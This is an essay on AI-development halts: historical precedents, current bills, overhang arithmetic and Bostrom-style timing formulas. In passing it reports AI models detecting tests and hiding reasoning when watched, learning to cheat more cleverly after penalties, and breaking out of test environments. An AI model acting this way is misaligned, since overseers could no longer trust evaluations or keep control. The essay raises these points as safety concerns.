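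The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons. It has no end date and is still in force, but it has no inspections, and countries have never agreed on a way to verify compliance. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed bad meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

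The Soviet programme also shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers, because the state could isolate and frighten tens of thousands of employees at once.

Restraint on human cloning has been more successful. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries banned cloning to produce babies. The United Nations could agree only on a non-binding declaration, in 2005, and the United States has no federal ban. No international body inspects laboratories for human cloning, yet nobody has shown that a cloned baby exists. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so trying the same thing on people would risk terrible harm, and there is very little demand for it. Rules and professional disapproval are probably only part of the reason that nobody is known to have cloned a person, since they didn't stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui from producing the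 gene-edited babies he announced in 2018.

### When the technology is valuable

None of these halts required people to give up anything close to the commercial value of AI. Older economic controls are a better comparison in that respect. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) describes England's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people frequently smuggled out machines and blueprints, and skilled workers left despite the bans. By the 1840s the government considered its policies futile and repealed them. Scher and colleagues mention that the American government used arms-export rules to restrict private use of cryptography until 1996. Both controls lasted for decades and may have slowed the spread of the technology, but neither contained it permanently.

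| Restraint | Commercial value given up | Who could break it | How visible a breach was | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear test moratorium | Little | A few governments | High for large tests | Ended after 34 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Little | A few governments | High | Its original parties have kept it since 1963 |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Uncertain at the time | A small number of laboratories | Low | Safety rules replaced it |
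| US funding pause on viruses | Little | Laboratories with US grants | High for grants | A review process replaced it |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Little | Many governments | Low | In force since 1975, but the Soviet Union broke it for years |
| Human cloning bans | Little | Many laboratories and clinics | Moderate | No confirmed births |
| English export bans | High | Many workers and merchants | Low | Repealed after decades of smuggling |

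These are only a few well-known cases, and they differ in many ways. But the restraints that lasted mostly banned something that few people badly wanted, or left another way to get it. It also helped if other countries could see violations. The Partial Test Ban Treaty covered only tests that others could easily detect, while the Soviet Union could break the Biological Weapons Convention because other governments couldn't see inside its laboratories. A formal treaty therefore wasn't enough to restrain biological weapons, and human cloning was restrained without one.

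AI is worth far more than anything the lasting bans covered. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *The Closing Window* predicts that AI companies will gain political influence and lobby against restraint, and that society will become more dependent on their products. A halt that let people keep using existing AI would meet less resistance. Political support for a halt may also be brief. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how the arrival of nuclear weapons temporarily made radical ideas possible, including the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal for international control.

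Only a few companies can train frontier models for now, which makes a halt easier to maintain. In that respect AI resembles nuclear testing in 1958. But if the cost of a dangerous training run fell from $1 billion to $1.7 million in 53 months, thousands of organisations could afford one. A halt would then have to control about as many actors as the cloning bans do, with much more demand for AI than there is for cloning.

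Satellites can spot a giant data centre, much as instruments can detect an atmospheric nuclear test, but research on algorithms is as easy to hide as work on biological weapons. A ban on large training runs that allowed research would probably be harder to sustain than the 1963 treaty, which banned atmospheric nuclear tests but allowed underground ones. Research on algorithms makes dangerous training runs smaller and therefore easier to hide, whereas underground testing didn't help anyone hide atmospheric tests.

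## Should a halt be temporary or permanent?

A halt gets harder to enforce each year, so most halts would end eventually, whether or not anyone planned it. Some proposals would stop AI development for a set time, others until it was safe to continue, and a bill in Congress would ban superintelligence for good.

### How each proposal would end

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for "at least 6 months". Sanders' office quoted that phrase three years later in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The wording set a minimum length but no end date. The institute wanted companies to spend the time writing shared safety rules with outside experts, but no leading company stopped training.

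The institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for a conditional halt. According to *Superintelligence ban*, it would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

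Anthropic wants the option of a temporary pause that several rivals would observe together, but the companies have not agreed on what conditions would end it or who would decide whether those conditions had been met.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

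| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end it | Who would decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Time, with a minimum of six months | The companies |
| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified |
| Anthropic's option | Frontier development at several companies | Conditions still to be agreed | Still to be agreed |
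| Sanders–Casar pause | Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more | A working department with clear rules | The new department |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Superintelligence and its "precursors" | Only repeal | Congress |

The condition for ending the Sanders–Casar pause concerns a government department rather than AI. A president who disliked the pause could fill the department's posts quickly and approve weak rules to end it. One who liked the pause could leave a few posts empty to prolong it, and a hostile Senate could do the same by refusing to confirm nominees. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but its opponents kept the Senate from confirming a director until July 2013.

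The problem with the permanent part is its broad definitions. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which today's best models arguably do already. The bill also bans any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen points out that the sponsors themselves said in September that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own account the bill would outlaw AI that companies already have. People could tolerate a bad definition in a six-month halt, but in a permanent ban it would remain until Congress amended the law.

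Violators could get up to 20 years in prison. The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, though some employees of leading AI companies supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). If this Congress doesn't pass it before January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Casar also wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement that would apply "until we have better control on the situation", so it would be another conditional halt.

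### What the time would buy

Amodei thinks that a halt in 2023 would have made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to a significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about alignment risks. He calls current models a "gold mine" of insight. He believes that if a slowdown gave companies even one or two more years before AI reached critical levels of capability, and they used that time to advance alignment, they could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong.

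Amodei is arguing for pacing, but a temporary halt could buy the same time. How much it would help depends on how quickly research reduces the risk. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, according to Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. This table starts from that figure:

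| Yearly fall in the risk | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 47% | 45% | 41% | 17% |
| 50% | 35% | 25% | 13% | 0.05% |
| 90% | 16% | 5% | 0.5% | Almost zero |

Amodei's claim is right if research halves the risk each year, but two years would barely help if the risk falls by only a tenth a year. Nobody has measured the real rate. Christiano warns that when developers penalise a model for cheating, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly, and no available fix is dependable yet.

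A halt could also speed up safety research. In one week of July, safety got only about 6% of Anthropic's research compute. If the company moved half of the rest to safety, safety researchers would have almost nine times as much. A halt would be worth much less if companies kept their usual priorities.

The time could be used for more than alignment. Christiano wants to slow down now so that companies and governments can build the security and institutions they would need to slow down more later. Kokotajlo, whose group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that society needs time to prepare as well as to solve the technical problems. Two years seems short for that, since passing a law and staffing an agency can take longer.

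People who favour a temporary halt disagree about when to start it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of general human-level work but before they deploy it widely. They could then study the system itself and use it in the research. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly rapid progress, and then diminishing returns. If people halted too early, they might decide the halt had been pointless and refuse to halt again when it mattered.

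*AI pause* answers that nobody can stop AI development at the exact second it becomes important, because braking takes time. It also argues that a pause now would make a later one more likely. I find no contradiction in taking both points seriously:

 a short early halt would give governments practice, and would still leave them free to stop again later. Bostrom's late halt would need nearly perfect timing. If AI research keeps accelerating, the best moment to stop might last only a few weeks.

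### The jump at the end

The main technical objection to a temporary halt is that chips and ideas would accumulate while it lasted, which researchers call an overhang. When the halt ended, developers could use them all at once, and Bostrom warns that the resulting leap could be riskier than steady progress. People would also have missed the chance to learn from the weaker systems in between.

Suppose that more chips and better algorithms each make the biggest possible training run three times as effective every year, or nine times together. After a two-year halt that stopped only training runs, the first new run could be 81 times as effective as the last one before the halt. The outcome changes a lot if the halt covers more than training:

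| What stops for two years | Gain waiting at the end | Normal progress it represents | Delay that remains after the jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training runs only | 81 times | 24 months | None |
| Training runs and chip-making | 9 times | 12 months | 12 months |
| Training runs and chip-making, with research at half speed | 3 times | 6 months | 18 months |
| Training runs, chip-making and research | None | None | 24 months |

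The table leaves out the few months that the new training run would take. In the first row, developers end up almost where they would have been without a halt, but get there in one leap. This is a strong argument against stopping only training runs, but a much weaker one against a halt that also limits chips and research.

The first row is also too pessimistic in some ways. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't train bigger models, and research would slow without new models to help. Governments could also end the halt in stages. If they let the largest training run become three times as effective every six months, developers would need two years to use up an 81-fold gain. Each stage would give evaluators a new model to study, though companies would press for bigger steps because they would already own the chips.

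People might also use a halt to adapt. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, notes that the public could meanwhile keep using current models, businesses could find new uses for them, and researchers could keep studying them.

### Waiting until it is safe

A halt with a fixed end date may end before researchers have finished their work. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of a new research organisation called Resolution, thinks full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. In Time in October 2026, he argued that the key answers may come too late. He thinks AI companies' alignment plans might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working as systems go from human level to far beyond it. People can check a human-level system's work fairly well, but they may be unable to check a superhuman system's. The most direct way to find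 out whether a method still works is to build the system it is supposed to make safe.

Irving told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that produces a podcast on AI risk, that the right time to slow down is "now". He thinks one company would find it hard to slow down alone, but that fewer than ten people would have to agree. He is asking for a slowdown and a wider range of alignment research, not a permanent ban. Still, his argument favours ending the slowdown when a condition is met rather than on a set date, because nobody can know in advance when a discovery will be made.

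Irving and Bostrom differ on when researchers will learn what they need to know. A long halt before the dangerous system exists wastes time if most of that knowledge comes from studying the system itself. But researchers need the answers before building it if it might already be beyond people's control by the time they can study it. Today's models have already broken out of test environments, so it is risky to count on a calm period for studying a much more capable one.

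Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wants developers to stop until they have clear evidence that self-improving systems are safe. In *Stop!*, Ralston (2026) compares people's future position to that of chimpanzees, which are so much less intelligent than people that nobody fears they will take over. He accepts that advanced AI would save lives, but thinks specialised systems, such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold, could save many of those lives without the danger.

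Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that only a worldwide prohibition would address the threat of extinction, and that slowing down would not. This is too strong, because a delay helps if people use it to make AI safer. But Miotti is right that a delay without such progress only postpones the danger. On 8 September 2026, Alex Sobel MP introduced a British bill that would prohibit superintelligence and require the government to seek an international ban.

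Some reasons for a halt would remain even if researchers solved alignment. In December 2026, Mowshowitz argued in *Being Against Handoverism* that the AI companies have no good plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent systems, even well-behaved ones. Not building them is the only plan he knows of that avoids handing over control and isn't at least as bad in other ways. Someone who values human self-government above longer lives or greater wealth would not see proof that a superintelligence was benevolent as a reason to lift the halt.

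Few supporters of a ban seem to want it to last forever, though. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, propose a treaty with no end date. But Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

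A halt with a strict enough condition for ending it could prevent everything that a permanent ban prevents, while leaving people free to change their minds. A permanent ban would also protect against future officials who might wrongly decide that the condition had been met, which has some value if they would face heavy commercial pressure. But it would also stop them from ending the halt when they had good evidence for doing so.

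### What evidence would be enough?

Passing safety tests would be the most obvious evidence, but it takes a great many tests to show that a risk is small. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each safety test 20% of the time, so it would pass five in a row about a third of the time. A system with a 10% risk would do so 59% of the time, so five passes would hardly distinguish the two. To be 95% confident that the risk was below 1%, evaluators would need about 300 passes in a row, and for a risk below 0.1%, about 3,000.

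Even these numbers hold only if a system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, passing thousands of tests may prove very little about how it behaves in real use.

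More persuasive evidence would come from methods that let researchers predict a new model's behaviour, including its failures, before testing it. If the predictions held over several generations of models, researchers would have some reason to trust them for the next one. Ending a halt in small stages would make such a test possible, because each prediction would cover only a modest increase in capability. A record of correct predictions would not fully answer Irving, since a method could work for five stages and fail at the sixth.

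Somebody would also have to judge the evidence. AI companies know their systems best but have the most to gain from resuming. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't establish whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. In 2025 the company reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Bernie Sanders' office complains that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have done little to honour their promises to stop if safeguards fell behind. The complaint was fairer in early September than it is now, after the pauses later in the autumn.

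Government experts would have less to gain, but politicians could appoint people who already agreed with them. The 2025 statement sensibly requires support from both scientists and the public, so that neither can end the halt alone. But it doesn't say how many scientists would count as a consensus, or whether a few eminent dissenters could block one. It also doesn't say which public has to agree. Americans might support resuming while most Indians opposed it, and a superintelligence would affect both.

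Bostrom thinks rules allowing development once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but doubts officials could write the criteria precisely enough. It would help to agree on the judges and the kinds of evidence before the halt starts, when nobody knows which company their decision will favour.

### What waiting costs

About 62 million people die each year. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so delaying it also puts lives at risk. He compares developing it to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

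His simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence succeeded. Building it immediately then increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

But this compares building superintelligence now with never building it. If safety improves over time, the best delay in years is:

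t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk today, r is the continuous rate at which research reduces it, m₀ is the current yearly death rate of 1/40, and m₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, there is no reason to wait. For a 50% risk that halves every year, r is 0.693 and the best delay is 3.9 years. The formula gives these delays for other cases:

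| Risk today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is most useful when research is fairly quick but doesn't finish almost at once. Bostrom also tries versions of the model in which people care less about the distant future, dislike gambling with their lives, or expect life to be much better afterwards. These assumptions change the delays, but very long delays remain unusual.

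The formula permits high risks. Under it, people should go ahead once the risk is down to 19% if the risk falls by 10% a year, or 69% if it falls by only 1% a year. Häggström, who was 58 when he wrote *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's acceleration of AI abhorrent in the present circumstances.

The assumed yearly death rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, makes waiting look more harmful than it is. About 62 million people die each year out of a population of about 8.3 billion, which is only 0.75%, because most people alive today are not close to death. With this lower rate, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from 8 months to about 11 years. The true figure would be somewhat lower than 11 years, because today's population would age in the meantime.

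The choice of whose lives to count matters even more. Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* considers only people who already exist, and in the discussion of the paper he says he wouldn't endorse this view all things considered. Somebody who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival would see a delay as harmful only because something else might destroy humanity first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* takes roughly this approach and finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational.

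Suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year. If the AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about 38 years, by which time the AI risk will be just under 1%. Bostrom's formula, which counts only the lifespans of existing people, gives 9.4 years for the same case. Neither calculation supports a permanent halt, as long as research keeps reducing the risk.

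Medical progress without superintelligence would also make waiting less harmful. Bostrom says that if people could foresee a 90% drop in the rate of age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. A halt that exempted specialised medical AI, as Ralston suggests, could therefore reduce the greatest harm of waiting, though nobody knows whether specialised systems could achieve that much.

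### The case against a permanent halt

A permanent halt would deny the benefits of superintelligence to future generations as well as to people now alive. Bostrom has long counted permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches its technological potential, as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. The comparison seems overstated for a society that could still improve its medicine, politics and art. A later generation could also lift a ban, whereas extinction can't be undone. But a ban that lasted forever would be a very large loss if people could have built superintelligence safely.

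Enforcing a halt also carries risks. Bostrom fears that a strong control apparatus could push the world towards totalitarianism, but that without tight enforcement, development would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. As compute caps become less effective, inspectors would have to watch smaller groups of chips and more researchers. A two-year halt might end before this monitoring became oppressive, but a permanent one would need inspection powers indefinitely, and each new government would inherit them.

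A post on the forum LessWrong in November 2026 argued that a pause would become an AI winter, a period like the mid-1970s or late 1980s, when disappointed investors and governments cut funding for AI. In a new winter, researchers, including those working on safety, might leave for other fields. Some critics expect that without new models to test ideas on, alignment research would stall and plausible but false theories would become orthodoxy.

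This worry is reasonable for a halt lasting decades, but less convincing for one lasting a year or two. Researchers would have far better models to study than they had before 2023, and companies could still earn money from those models. Past AI winters also ended. Governments could reduce the risk by funding safety research throughout the halt, instead of relying on companies whose growth they had restricted.

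In a passage quoted by Common Dreams, Amodei gives three reasons for opposing even a pause: authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. A halt that included China would address only the first. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. The answer would show how much of the disagreement is about rivals rather than the value of superintelligence.

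### How a halt can change its length

A temporary halt can become permanent without anybody deciding that it should. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps thinking "not yet". Officials might likewise postpone the end of a halt each time it approached, because the danger of resuming would be immediate and the benefits distant. Even consistent officials could keep extending it. If the people in charge were always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, their successors would probably prefer the same.

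The legal default can have a similar effect. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026, would stop construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, 41 senators could keep the moratorium going indefinitely. If it instead expired on a set date unless Congress renewed it, 41 senators could end it by blocking renewal.

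Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, prefers a moratorium to a pause, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. "Pause" suggests that work will resume, so people who want to extend the halt have to justify it. A moratorium shifts that burden to those who want to resume. A moratorium seems the better default for a technology that people may be unable to recall, provided someone can eventually lift it.

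A halt meant to be permanent can also turn out to be temporary. One Congress can't stop the next from repealing its laws, and countries can leave treaties. Developers might find a way to build dangerous AI that the ban's definitions don't cover.

A law could guard against the halt expiring without a decision or continuing only because a minority blocked a vote. The halt would stay in force until Congress lifted it, but Congress would have to vote on it every two years. Congress has guaranteed similar votes on trade agreements. Evaluators would publish their evidence before each vote, and a simple majority in each chamber could approve the next stage of development, subject to the president's signature.
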